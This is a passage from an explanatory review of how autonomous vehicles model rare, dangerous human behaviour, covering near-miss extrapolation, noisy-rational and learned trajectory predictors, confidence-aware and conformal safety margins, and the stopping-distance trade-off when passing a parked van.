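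The comparison with older simulators is more convincing. Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise with two standard models in which cars follow fixed rules, and every estimate was either zero or statistically invalid. Extrapolation needs realistic near misses, but the rule-based cars kept to nearly identical paths and produced irregular clusters of near misses that the curve could not fit. Earlier researchers had obtained useful results from one of these models, but only after adjusting it to traffic recorded at the junction they were studying.

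Anis and colleagues use the most dangerous moment in each short window of driving instead of every encounter beyond a threshold. They also include near misses with kerbs and central reservations, which most studies leave out. On 28 sections of a Miami boulevard, their model scored between 0.75 and 0.89 on a measure of how well it ranks riskier cases above safer ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A good ranking can help a city decide which junction to fix first, but the predicted number of crashes could still be wrong.

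### The shifted power law

Near misses are the product of many small decisions to brake, accelerate or steer. Wang Chen and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison looked for a pattern in those decisions. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, they trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, together with a standard deviation, the usual measure of how far the real value is likely to stray. They divided each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation and found that the sizes of the results followed a simple formula:

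probability of a deviation greater than z = (1 + z/a)^(1/k), where a > 0 and k < 0

This is the generalised Pareto distribution again, with a threshold of zero and a shape of −k. Because k is negative, the shape is positive and the distribution has no upper limit.

The human driving data came from drone recordings of German motorways in the highD dataset, and of two US junctions and a Chinese motorway in the CitySim dataset. The automated driving data came from Waymo, from Argoverse 2, which covers several US cities, and from tests of ordinary cars using adaptive cruise control. The formula fitted well, with an average R² of about 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. The lowest value was 0.74, for sideways movement on the Chinese motorway.

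Chen and colleagues were most interested in deviations beyond five standard deviations. They divided the observed share of such deviations by the share each model predicted. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a higher ratio means the model underestimates how often such deviations occur. The ratio averaged about 70,000 for the Gaussian and 0.88 for the shifted power law, though individual results for the shifted power law ranged from 0.17 to 1.86. For the best version of Student's t, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian, the ratio averaged between 3.5 and 7.9, depending on the dataset.

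The figure of 70,000 exaggerates the Gaussian's weakness, because much of it comes from the network's standard deviations being too small. With Chen and colleagues' average values for human drivers (a fixed at 5 and k at −0.21), the power law puts 3.7 percent of deviations beyond five predicted standard deviations and implies that the true standard deviation is about 2.2 times the predicted one. A Gaussian widened to match would put 2.3 percent beyond the same point, which is too low by a factor of less than two. The tail is still heavier than a Gaussian's, though, and beyond ten predicted standard deviations even the widened Gaussian is too low by a factor of about a thousand.

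Chen and colleagues then used both distributions to simulate traffic. Every 0.2 seconds, each simulated vehicle received a random acceleration drawn from the distribution being tested. With the Gaussian, simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. With the power law, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with a real US rate of about 2. Automated cars simulated with the power law had 1.3 crashes per million miles, compared with a reference range of 0.6 to 1.0. Neither power-law result differed significantly from its benchmark.

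Those rates rest on very few crashes. The paper does not give the counts, but its test statistics imply about four for human drivers and eight for automated cars. With four crashes, the true simulated rate could be anywhere from 0.9 to 8 per million miles, so agreement with the benchmark of 2 is a weak test. The benchmark is also a poor match because it is a US rate and the simulated drivers were on German motorways. The simulations do show that Gaussian noise produces too few crashes and that heavier-tailed noise brings the rate to roughly the right size. A more precise test would need many more simulated miles, or importance sampling to make crashes more frequent.

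### Are crashes just extreme near misses?

Both methods assume that crashes lie further out on the same curve as less dangerous behaviour. This is plausible when two attentive drivers misjudge a gap, because one of them usually brakes in time, sometimes only just, and occasionally too late.

But some crashes may come from a different process. A driver who is reading a message and never sees the red light does not brake at all, rather than braking late. Suppose a junction has 10,000 near misses a year between attentive drivers, with the scale of 0.3 and shape of −0.2 from the table, so that the curve predicts no crashes. Suppose also that twice a year someone drives through the red light without looking and hits another car. A few hours of video would almost certainly miss both crashes, and the estimate would still be zero. Many US road deaths involve distraction or alcohol, so such cases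 are too common to set aside.

One reply is that inattentive drivers have near misses too. Most people who run a red light without looking do not hit anyone, because the junction is empty or someone else brakes. Some come very close, and those near misses enter the data like any others. The mathematics also holds for a mixture of attentive and inattentive drivers, provided the threshold is strict enough. However, if inattentive drivers dominate only among the closest encounters, the threshold might have to be 0.3 seconds instead of 1.5, and a few hours of video would contain hardly any encounters that close.

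The method could also be judged by its results, whatever causes the crashes, but the results so far are too imprecise to settle whether it works, and one counts against it. The neural network that Liu and colleagues used also produced crashes of its own. At one junction it produced 27 in five simulated hours, equivalent to about 47,000 a year, where the police had recorded fewer than three a year. At three other junctions it produced none. Yet its times to collision closely resembled those in real traffic. Liu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training data that contained too few crashes for the network to learn the behaviour that causes them. The results show that a model can get near misses right and still get crashes badly wrong, but they do not prove that human crashes have separate causes from near misses, because some of the simulated crashes may be software faults.

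Chen and colleagues' simulation has the opposite weakness. Its random deviations change every 0.2 seconds, so it does not directly represent a driver who looks away for three seconds. If such lapses cause a large share of real crashes, a simulation that matches the real total without them must produce too many crashes of other kinds.

The most practical approach is to estimate each process separately and add up the results. Some earlier studies did this by type of crash, fitting one curve to rear-end conflicts and another to crossing conflicts. Doing the same for attentive and inattentive drivers requires knowing who was looking at the road, which roadside sensors rarely record. The in-car cameras in SHRP 2 recorded this, but only for one of the drivers involved.

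## Predicting what people will do

A system driving a car towards a child at the kerb has to estimate the probability that the child will step into the road in the next few seconds. Crash rates don't provide this because they describe thousands of people over a year. Engineers call the component that estimates this probability the human model. Some human models start from a theory of how people choose, and others learn from recordings of what people did.

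### The noisy-rational model

The noisy-rational model assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the action that serves them best. It has stayed popular in robotics because it is simple, according to Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*. Each available action has a value to the person, and a formula turns the values into probabilities:

probability of an action = e^(θ × its value) ÷ the sum of e^(θ × value) over all available actions

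Here θ is the rationality coefficient, which sets how reliably people choose the best action. At 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost never make a mistake. Developers can set the values by hand or estimate them by finding those that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose a pedestrian values waiting at 0 and stepping out in front of a car at −4. With a coefficient of 1, the chance of stepping out is e^(−4) ÷ (1 + e^(−4)), or about 1.8 percent. With a coefficient of 3, it is about 6 in a million. If a fleet passed 1,000 such pedestrians a day, about 18 would step out each day in the first case, and about one every five months in the second.

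Engineers have to fit the coefficient to choices that people make often, such as which of two similar gaps in traffic to use. The table compares stepping out with a minor mistake of that sort, in which the person picks an option that is worse by 1.

| Rationality coefficient | Chance of the minor mistake | Chance of stepping out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1 in 56 |
| 2 | 12% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 2.2 | 10% | 1 in 6,600 |
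| 3 | 5% | 1 in 163,000 |

Telling a 12 percent rate of minor mistakes from a 10 percent rate would take a lot of data, yet the chances of stepping out that they imply differ by a factor of more than two. Watching for the rare action itself helps little. If researchers observe 1,000 pedestrians and nobody steps out, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, so any coefficient above about 1.45 is consistent with the data.

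People also differ. Suppose 99 pedestrians in 100 have a coefficient of 3 and the other is drunk and has a coefficient of 1. The true chance that a random pedestrian steps out is then about 186 in a million, nearly all of it due to the drunk pedestrians. Their minor mistakes barely affect the average, so a single coefficient fitted to everyone's minor mistakes would be 2.95, which predicts about 7 in a million. Some systems adjust the coefficient while they watch a person, but they still need a starting value.

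The prediction also depends on how the options are listed. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) imagine a person who can go left by one path or right by three nearly identical ones, all equally good. The formula gives each path 25 percent, so it predicts a 75 percent chance of going right, when 50 percent would be more sensible. The same effect can inflate the predicted probability of a rare action. If the software lists ten slightly different ways of stepping out instead of one, the 1.8 percent chance becomes 15 percent. Bobu and colleagues correct for this by giving a path less weight when there are others similar to it.

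### Learned trajectory predictors

A learned predictor does not need a list of values. One example is the neural network in *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which predicts the paths of vehicles and pedestrians. It takes in the recent positions, speeds and headings of the person and everyone nearby, along with a map of lanes and crosswalks. It outputs a set of possible paths over the next few seconds, each with a probability. It also predicts a spread around every point on a path, because the person may be a little ahead of that point or to one side of it.

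Waymo uses a predictor of the same general kind. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) describes two uncertainties in its predictions. The choice between paths reflects uncertainty about which route the person intends to take, and the spread reflects uncertainty about where on that route they will be at a given moment. The spread widens the further ahead the network predicts.

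In training, the software compares this output with the one path the person took. SAIL's main loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, has three parts. The first is the average distance between the true path and the nearest predicted one. The second is a penalty for giving the true positions a low probability under the predicted spread. The third is a penalty for giving the right path a low probability, p. A standard form of this penalty is −ln(p), which is close to 0 for a confident correct prediction and 13.8 for a path given a probability of one in a million.

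Even a penalty of that size hardly affects the average loss when the case is rare. If a child runs out once in a million cases and a network predicts a chance of one in a billion, its estimate is a thousand times too low, but the error raises the average loss by only about 6 millionths.

### What average scores hide

Researchers usually score predictors by distance. One such measure, the final error, is the distance between where the person ended up and where the nearest predicted path ended. Rao and colleagues tested SAIL on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 driving scenes. For predictions two seconds ahead, its final error averaged 0.23 metres over all cases but 1.58 metres on the hardest 1 percent, as ranked by an older predictor's errors. On those hard cases, SAIL's error was 29 percent lower than the next-best method's 2.22 metres. Because they make up only 1 percent of the total, that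 improvement lowers the overall average by just 6 millimetres.

A stricter test ranks each predictor's cases by its own errors and compares the worst 1 percent. At six seconds ahead, with five guesses allowed, SAIL and LAformer, a predictor from 2024, had the same average final error of 2.42 metres. But on the worst 1 percent of each predictor's cases, the error averaged 17.21 metres for SAIL and 19.03 metres for LAformer.

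SAML, presented by Rao, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving*, has the best published result on this test. Its final error was 2.34 metres overall and 14.72 metres on the worst 1 percent of cases. This clearly improves on SAIL, but 14.72 metres is still about three car lengths. Most of the behaviour that kills people is also far rarer than one case in a hundred.

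Another problem with scoring only the nearest path is that the score ignores the probability the network assigned to that path. A predictor that lists "steps into the road" as its fifth guess, at 0.01 percent, gets full credit if the pedestrian steps out, even though a car that disregarded such unlikely paths would have kept going.

### What counts as a long-tail trajectory

These scores depend on which cases count as the tail, and researchers disagree about that. Many choose the cases that an existing predictor got most wrong. The SAML paper objects that this selection reflects the weaknesses of that predictor. It also rejects using software to cluster paths and treating the small clusters as rare, because the clusters are hard to interpret and change with the settings. SAML instead calculates a "tail index" from the motion, using abrupt changes of speed or direction, curvature, irregular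 stopping and starting, and the risk of collision with others. The SAIL paper keeps prediction error but adds collision risk, based on time to collision, and the complexity of the movement.

Prediction error and collision risk pick out largely different cases. The SAIL paper compares the 5 percent of cases with the largest prediction errors and the 5 percent with the highest collision risk. Of all the cases on either list, only 1.4 percent were on both, whereas two unrelated lists of that size would share about 2.6 percent by chance. When each list held the top fifth of cases, the overlap was 10.7 percent, against 11.1 percent expected by chance. The paper takes the decline in overlap as the lists narrow as a sign that extreme cases become more distinct, but a simpler reading is that a large prediction error is almost no guide to danger. A predictor could therefore improve greatly on the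 cases with the largest errors without getting any better at the dangerous ones.

Collision risk is more relevant to safety, though it also flags cars that follow each other closely and steadily, which are easy to predict. Complexity of movement can miss dangerous behaviour. The woman in Tempe walked across the road at a steady pace, so she would have scored low on complexity and counted as a tail case only because her path crossed the car's.

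A model can recognise that a case is unusual and still mispredict what the person will do. Rao, Wang and colleagues show two of SAML's failures. In one, SAML predicted that a car on a two-way road would go forward, but it unexpectedly reversed. In the other, a car stood at an angle that suggested it was about to back into a parking space. SAML predicted that it would reverse, but the car moved forward to adjust its position.

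### Getting more from the same recordings

SAIL improves its tail scores without new driving data. It makes altered copies of recorded paths, by shifting or simplifying them or hiding some of their points, and trains the network to group unusual cases that resemble each other. SAIL is slightly less accurate on ordinary cases, where its average error along the path was 0.16 metres, against 0.14 for the best rival. Altered copies also cannot show how a person behaves in a situation that nobody recorded. The amount of recorded data appears to matter too. Training another model, SAML, on half the data raised its final error by 9 percent overall but by 31 percent on the worst 1 percent of cases.

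Another approach is to predict the extremes directly. In *On Learning the Tail Quantiles of Driving Behavior Distributions*, Tee, De Candido and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car that has to brake with another close behind it. The car needs an estimate of the worst realistic response of the driver behind. Planning for the average response is too optimistic, and planning for the physical worst case, in which that driver accelerates, leaves the car no safe option. They therefore estimate quantiles. A driver exceeds the 99 percent quantile of their acceleration one time in a hundred.

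Training a network to predict a quantile requires a loss that weights underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 99 percent quantile, the loss penalises guessing too low 99 times as heavily as guessing too high by the same amount, so the best guess is the level that only 1 percent of outcomes exceed. On the German motorway recordings in highD, a network trained this way had a 3 percent lower loss at the 99 percent quantile than one that assumed a Gaussian distribution. Its loss was 14 percent lower at the 99.9 percent quantile and 30 percent lower at the 0.1 percent quantile, which covers the hardest braking. A more elaborate method that learns all quantiles at once did worse than the Gaussian at both of those extremes, possibly because it is trained on randomly chosen quantiles, few of which are extreme.

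Tee and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot overcome the shortage of extreme data, so they concentrate on levels like 99 percent. In recordings with 25 frames a second, a one-in-a-hundred acceleration occurs on average every four seconds. A driver who sustained it for several seconds would be much rarer, but Tee and colleagues have no formula for how much rarer. Estimates for more extreme levels need an assumption about the shape of the tail, such as the shifted power law.

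In *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) adapted the noisy-rational model to produce dangerous driving. They studied cut-ins, in which a driver changes lanes in front of another car. They replaced the model's single rationality coefficient with three, one each for keeping a safe gap, keeping a safe time to collision, and making progress. A coefficient can also be negative, which makes the driver tend to act against that goal. The ordinary model can at worst produce a driver who chooses at random, but negative coefficients for the two safety goals and a positive one for progress produce a driver who cuts in fast and close.

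The signs of the three coefficients give eight types of driver. A search program tries the types in simulation and looks for coefficients that often lead to a near-crash, which Sarkar and Czarnecki defined as a gap of a centimetre or less while the other car is moving. About 1 run in 1,800 ended in a near-crash in ordinary simulation, compared with 3 to 4 percent of runs with their method or the standard alternative. They report that their method needed about 10,000 times less simulation than the ordinary approach and 33 percent less than the standard alternative. The 33 percent figure is doubtful, because they report a higher near-crash rate for the standard alternative but also claim that their own method produced more near-crashes.

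A mixture of these drivers, fitted to 74,449 cut-ins recorded in Michigan, matched held-out data well over the whole range of gaps and times to collision. But the search picks reckless coefficients because they cause near-crashes, and nobody observed how many people drive that way. To estimate a real-world rate, the method has to weight each simulated cut-in by how likely it is under ordinary driving (importance sampling). The method reduces the simulation needed to study near-crashes, and the driver types help engineers see what sort of driving causes them, but the probability of a near-crash still comes from the existing data.

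### Bringing in knowledge from elsewhere

Psychologists and economists have studied how people take risks for decades, and Kwon and colleagues used some of that work to improve the noisy-rational model. They adopted cumulative prospect theory, which replaces the true values and probabilities with the ones people seem to perceive. People typically treat small probabilities as larger than they are:

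perceived probability = p^δ ÷ (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

With δ at 0.7, for instance, a 5 percent chance counts as 11 percent. Suppose a driver approaching a yellow light has a 5 percent chance of a $500 ticket if she carries on, and will pay a $40 late fee if she stops. The expected fine is $25, so carrying on is the better choice. But if she treats the chance as 11 percent, the expected fine seems to be about $54, and she stops. Another part of the theory can give losses more weight than gains of the same size.

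Kwon and colleagues gave 30 people online a similar choice. Most said they would stop even when the light had only a 5 percent chance of turning red, which made stopping the worse option. The prospect-theory model could reproduce this, but the noisy-rational model could not, because it always gives the best action the highest probability. When the chance of red was 95 percent and stopping was the better option, the two models did equally well.

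A follow-up experiment tested the idea on a robot arm that helped people stack cups. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed four times in five, so it was worth 21 on average. The ten participants built the stable tower in 75 percent of trials. The robot with the prospect-theory model predicted this choice and got in their way less, and the human-robot pairs finished sooner.

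Most of these people chose the cautious option even when it was the worse one. To test the model on reckless driving, the researchers invented drivers who ran lights that would probably turn red, and showed that the model could fit them. This shows that the model is flexible, but it isn't evidence of how real people take deadly risks. The model also requires the robot to know the odds and rewards the person faces, and its extra parameters can overfit when data is scarce. It puts the perceived values through the same formula with the same rationality coefficient, so the probability of a very bad choice is as sensitive to that coefficient as before. Prospect theory adds information about deliberate gambles, but it is of little use for predicting behaviour that involves no deliberate gamble, such as that of a child who never looked.

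Knowing people's goals can help predict what they will do on roads that a network wasn't trained on. In *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021) compared a learned predictor with a planning-based one. The planner assumes that drivers want to make progress, drive smoothly and avoid collisions, and it works out the path that best achieves this. They trained both on recorded traffic. In one experiment, the training data included only vehicles that took a particular exit from a roundabout, and the test included the other exits. The other experiments used new maps or added noise to the recorded positions. They also trained a classifier to spot bad forecasts from the learned predictor and switch to the planner. The table gives the average error in metres.

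| Predictor | Familiar exit | New exits | New maps | Noisy positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.53 | 2.96 | 1.69 | 7.09 |
| Planning-based | 0.72 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Learned, with the classifier switching to the planner | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.06 |

The learned predictor was better in situations like those it was trained on, but at the new exits it sometimes predicted that vehicles would swerve towards the exit in its training data or drive through obstacles. The classifier caught many of these mistakes because it had learned to recognise features of bad forecasts, such as a path that leaves the road or ignores a stop sign. It can miss a wrong forecast that looks plausible. A popular alternative is to train several networks and treat their forecasts as unreliable when they differ. With five networks, the error at the new exits was 1.27 metres, because the networks often made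 the same wrong forecast.

Both predictors were basic, and Sun and colleagues expected better networks to reduce such failures but not eliminate them. The planner supplies information that the recordings lack. Uber's fix after the Tempe crash was similar. Engineers let the software assign pedestrians the goal of crossing mid-block, which required no recording of anyone being hit there. But the experiments changed the roads and the sensor data, not the drivers. A planner assumes that people try to stay safe, so it would predict that a driver about to run a red light will stop. It therefore helps much less with reckless or inattentive people than with ordinary people in unfamiliar places.

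Researchers at Waymo and their academic partners have tried to model attention and surprise, which determine how quickly a person reacts when somebody else does something dangerous. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues measure surprise with the learned predictor described earlier:

surprise = ln(probability density of the most likely position ÷ probability density of the actual position)

The result is 0 when a road user does the most expected thing and 4.6 when the actual position was a hundred times less likely than the most expected one. They tried this and other measures on two events recorded by Waymo cars, a sudden cut-in and an abrupt stop during a right turn, which are only enough to illustrate the idea. Any errors in the predictor's probabilities also carry over into the measure, so it adds no information about how often such events happen.

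*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) presents a fuller driver model that does use outside information. Its simulated driver has human limits. It judges other vehicles by how large they appear and how fast that size grows, but it cannot detect growth below a certain rate, so it is late to notice slow changes far away. It expects other vehicles to obey the rules of the road, for example by staying in their lane, but drops that expectation for a vehicle that has started to break them. Surprise builds up while events differ from what the driver wants and expects, and the driver chooses a new plan only when that surprise reaches a threshold. Moving the foot between pedals then takes another 0.2 seconds.

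Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a car ahead braking hard and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. For the first they used earlier braking studies, including real-world data from SHRP 2, and for the second a British simulator experiment. They then tested the model, without further adjustment, on a Canadian experiment in which a car turned into the driver's path without giving way. They report that the model closely reproduced when people reacted, which manoeuvre they chose and how they carried it out. This is better evidence than a good fit to the data used for adjustment, though it covers only one new situation. To save computation, they gave the model only the traffic rules relevant to each situation instead of a general set. The other car also never responded to the driver.

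Waymo has used simpler models of this kind in its safety work. Its human collision-avoidance models draw on recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), so they contain information that ordinary driving logs mostly lack. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a response-time model in which drivers react faster to a surprising event the more quickly it unfolds. Waymo fitted this model to drivers who had their eyes on the road when the conflict began, so it can predict how an attentive driver will respond to someone else's dangerous behaviour, but not how often drivers will be looking at their phones.

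## Noticing when a person departs from the prediction

No model of human behaviour can list every unusual thing a person might do, but a system can keep comparing its forecasts with what the person does. When the two stop matching, it can widen its forecasts and leave the person more room.

### Confidence-aware prediction

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) builds this idea on the noisy-rational model. It uses the model's rationality coefficient to measure how well the model fits the person's behaviour, rather than how reliably the person chooses the best action. For example, someone who walks around a coffee spill may appear irrational under the model only because the robot's map omits the spill.

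The robot starts with about ten possible values of the coefficient and a belief in each, meaning the probability that it is the right one. Whenever it observes an action, it updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new belief in a value = old belief × probability of the action under that value ÷ sum of these products over all values

The robot then forecasts the person's movement step by step, weighting the forecast for each value by the probability it assigns to that value. High values give a narrow forecast that leads straight to the expected goal, and low values give one that spreads in every direction. The robot then replans, rejecting any path where the chance of a collision at any point is above 1 percent, and observes the person's next action.

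The pedestrian in the earlier example values waiting at 0 and stepping out at −4. Suppose a system considers only two values of the coefficient, and the pedestrian steps out.

| Coefficient | Belief before | Chance of stepping out | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 0.0006% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 40% | 99.8% |

Stepping out is so improbable under the high value that a single step nearly rules that value out. If the pedestrian faces the same choice again a moment later, the forecast chance of going further into the road is 40 percent, up from 0.4 percent before the step.

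The update is slower if the pedestrian has been standing still for a while, because each observation of waiting raises the belief in the high value. After 20 observations of waiting, one step raises the belief in the low value to only 2.3 percent, though a second step raises it above 99.9 percent. If the system makes ten observations a second and the pedestrian has waited for a minute, it needs 29 observations of stepping out, or nearly three seconds, before the low value becomes the more probable one. Fisac and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the beliefs slightly back towards equal between observations, so that old evidence counts for less.

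The test replayed 48 walks recorded from 16 people while a simulated quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) flew through the same space. It compared the adaptive version of the method with two versions that fixed the coefficient, one at 10, which makes the robot rely on its model whatever happens, and one at 0.05, which makes it almost ignore the model. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked round a spill missing from the robot's map, the adaptive version kept further away from them than either fixed version and reached its own goal sooner. When people headed for a goal the robot did not know about, all three kept a similar distance from them, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster.

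These results are encouraging, but walking round a spill is a much milder departure than running into a road, and people in a recording cannot react to a drone. The 1 percent limit applies only to the riskiest single moment on a path, so the risk over the whole path can be higher. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate of risk is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

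### Setting margins from past mistakes

Conformal prediction sets a safety margin from a predictor's past errors, so unlike confidence-aware prediction, it does not require a model of what the person wants. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) shows that the method works with any predictor, including a neural network that nobody fully understands.

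Suppose a developer wants a margin that holds 90 percent of the time and has recordings of 999 pedestrians that the predictor never saw in training. The developer runs the predictor on each one, measures how far the person ended up from the predicted position, and sorts the 999 errors from smallest to largest. The margin is the 900th error. With n recordings and a permitted failure rate of δ, the rule is:

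margin = the error at position (n + 1)(1 − δ) in the sorted list, rounded up

If the next pedestrian comes from the same population as the recorded ones, the predictor's error for them is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 900 smallest. This is true however bad the predictor is, although a bad predictor produces a margin too wide to be useful.

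Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, use such margins in a planner, which keeps the robot at least that much further away from each predicted position. They divide the permitted failure rate among the steps of the journey because the margins have to hold at every step. A rate of 5 percent over 20 steps leaves 0.25 percent for each, which requires at least 399 recordings. A failure rate of one in a million at a single step would require at least 999,999. With fewer recordings than required, the rule gives an infinite margin.

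The guarantee is also an average over everyone the system meets. If one pedestrian in 1,000 runs out, the margin could fail for every runner and still hold for 99.9 percent of pedestrians. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that a simple version of the method for classifying images tends to fail too often on hard groups and too rarely on easy ones. They add that a guarantee for every individual case is impossible in general. A developer could calculate a separate margin for runners, but that would require many recordings of runners and a way to recognise them before they run.

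### When behaviour shifts

Conformal prediction also assumes that people will behave as they did in the recordings. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Environments Shift* that the guarantee no longer holds if they don't. A common remedy is to adjust the margin during use. For a target failure rate of 10 percent, the system might widen the margin by 9 centimetres after every miss and narrow it by 1 centimetre after every success, so that the changes cancel out when one prediction in ten misses.

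Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, trained a robot to stay out of margins that adjust in this way. In a simulated crowd of 20 people, it reached its goal in 96.9 percent of runs and collided with someone in 2.9 percent. When a fifth of the people could move at up to 2 metres per second, it reached its goal in 87.2 percent of runs and collided in 12.8 percent. Two earlier robots collided in 27 and 30 percent of runs in the same crowd, so the margins help, but the collision rate still more than quadrupled. An adaptive margin widens only after someone has gone outside it. Its guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so the margin can fail whenever someone runs and still meet the guarantee by holding while everyone else walks.

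Rahaman and colleagues try to widen the margin before the misses happen. Their system measures an observable feature of current conditions, such as how fast others are drifting sideways. A generative model trained on a range of conditions then produces sample prediction errors to match, and the system adds an allowance for that model's own inaccuracy. In a simulated corridor with two other road users, these margins met their 90 percent target in all ten test conditions. With margins from one fixed set of recordings, the robot often broke its safety limit when it could not replan on the way. But the conditions differed only mildly. For example, the others' speeds ranged from 0.55 to 1.05 metres per second instead of 0.5 to 1.0. Knowing that a street is busier or faster than usual also isn't enough to identify which person is about to run.

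The system's own caution can also cause a shift, because people respond to how it moves. Lindemann and colleagues assumed that this does not happen. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated three vehicles that reacted to one another. The margins were meant to fail 10 percent of the time, but 40.4 percent of positions fell outside them. Binny and Dixit then collected new data with the margins in use, retrained the predictor and recalculated the margins. After four rounds of this, the failure rate was 7.1 percent. With two vehicles, the original margins were too wide. They failed 0.3 percent of the time against a target of 15 percent, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other.

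Margins that are too wide can stop a robot altogether. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a planner that treats the margins as a penalty while planning a path, then checks the finished path against them in full. If the path fails, the robot tries alternatives, such as slowing down or holding still, and brakes if none of them passes. In a simulated crowd of eight people, an older adaptive method produced such large margins that the robot reached its goal in only 20 percent of runs. With the new margins it reached its goal in every run, but it collided in 20 percent of runs, compared with 10 percent for the older method. The main comparison used ten trials per setting, so the difference may be a single collision.

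They also prove a limit on how often the robot gets too close to someone. Over a long period, that share of moments is at most the sum of three numbers:

- the permitted failure rate
- the share of moments when the robot has lost track of someone nearby
- the share of moments when no available action passes the check

A child who runs out from behind a van adds to the last two numbers, and the proof puts no ceiling on either.

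### Predicting the danger itself

A system can estimate danger directly instead of forecasting a person's position and adding a margin. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) define criticality as the probability that a safety-critical event will occur within a particular time step, given the current state of the system and its surroundings. They tested their method on two simulations that don't involve people, one of a lunar lander that may crash and one of a two-legged walker that may fall over. Ordinary moments outnumbered critical ones by 12,600 to 1 for the lander and about 15,600 to 1 for the walker.

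To counter this imbalance, Bai and colleagues train in three stages, each of which makes critical moments a larger part of the data:

1. A scoring model sees pairs of moments, one critical and one ordinary, and learns to give the critical one a higher score. Moments with low scores are discarded as safe.
2. A classifier trains on all the critical moments and only those ordinary ones that the scoring model failed to discard. One half of the network sees both kinds in equal numbers, and the other half sees a random sample.
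3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the last layers of the classifier, using only simulated runs that ended in a crash or a fall.

The table gives the recall and implied precision after each stage. Bai and colleagues show precision only as a curve, so the precision values here are calculated from the shares of critical and ordinary moments that the model classified correctly, assuming the test data were as unbalanced as the training data.

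| After stage | Lander: recall | Lander: precision | Walker: recall | Walker: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 0.16% | 87.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 0.5% | 90.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 93.1% | 0.07% |

The later stages raised the lander's precision about fivefold with almost no loss of recall, and improved both measures for the walker. But because critical moments are so rare, only about one alarm in 120 was real for the lander and one in 1,400 for the walker. A stricter threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more events. These figures somewhat understate performance, because an alarm shortly before the labelled moment counts as false, even though a driver or a car needs early warning.

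### When the warning comes too late

Even a good detector needs time to gather evidence. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, calculated the shortest time a robot could take to learn that its model does not cover what a person is doing. For someone walking through a simulated bookstore, this time ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where they started. A car at 30 mph travels 12 metres in 0.9 seconds and 36 metres in 2.72 seconds, and even with hard braking it needs about another 13 metres to stop.

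In another of Bajcsy's simulations, a robot car merges into a roundabout beside a human driver. The car can move closer while the driver cooperates. When the driver's behaviour stops fitting the model, the car goes back to guarding against the worst the driver could do. This only works if the car still has enough room when it switches.

A system that reacts to weaker evidence gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. A car that brakes for every false alarm is slow and annoying, and it may be hit from behind. Waiting for confirmation is also risky. In Tempe, Uber's one-second delay used up most of the time left before impact.

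Some people also behave normally until the last moment. A driver approaching a red light at 30 mph can still stop by braking hard 15 metres before the line, about 1.1 seconds away. Until then, a driver who has not seen the light may move exactly like one who always brakes late. A child standing at the kerb may give even less warning. If the movements are the same, the system can only tell such people apart using other evidence, such as where they are looking. Without it, safety depends on the probability the system had already given the dangerous action and on whether the automated car had already slowed down.

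## Choosing an action when an unlikely behaviour would be disastrous

Suppose a car is about to pass a parked van, and a child may step out from behind it 12 metres ahead. The van hides the child, so the car gets no warning, and its main protection is the speed it has already chosen. It takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². From a speed of v metres per second:

stopping distance = 0.5v + v²/14

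From 30 km/h the car needs about 9 metres and stops in time. From 50 km/h it needs nearly 21 metres, and it hits the child at about 40 km/h. The highest speed from which it can stop within 12 metres is just under 36 km/h. Above that, the impact speed rises quickly. A car that starts at 40 km/h hits the child at 21 km/h, and one that starts at 45 km/h hits the child at 31 km/h.

Slowing down delays a van slightly on every pass but prevents a disaster on very few. Engineers have several rules for weighing the delay against the risk of disaster, and these rules can give different speeds for the same van.

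### Three rules for choosing a speed

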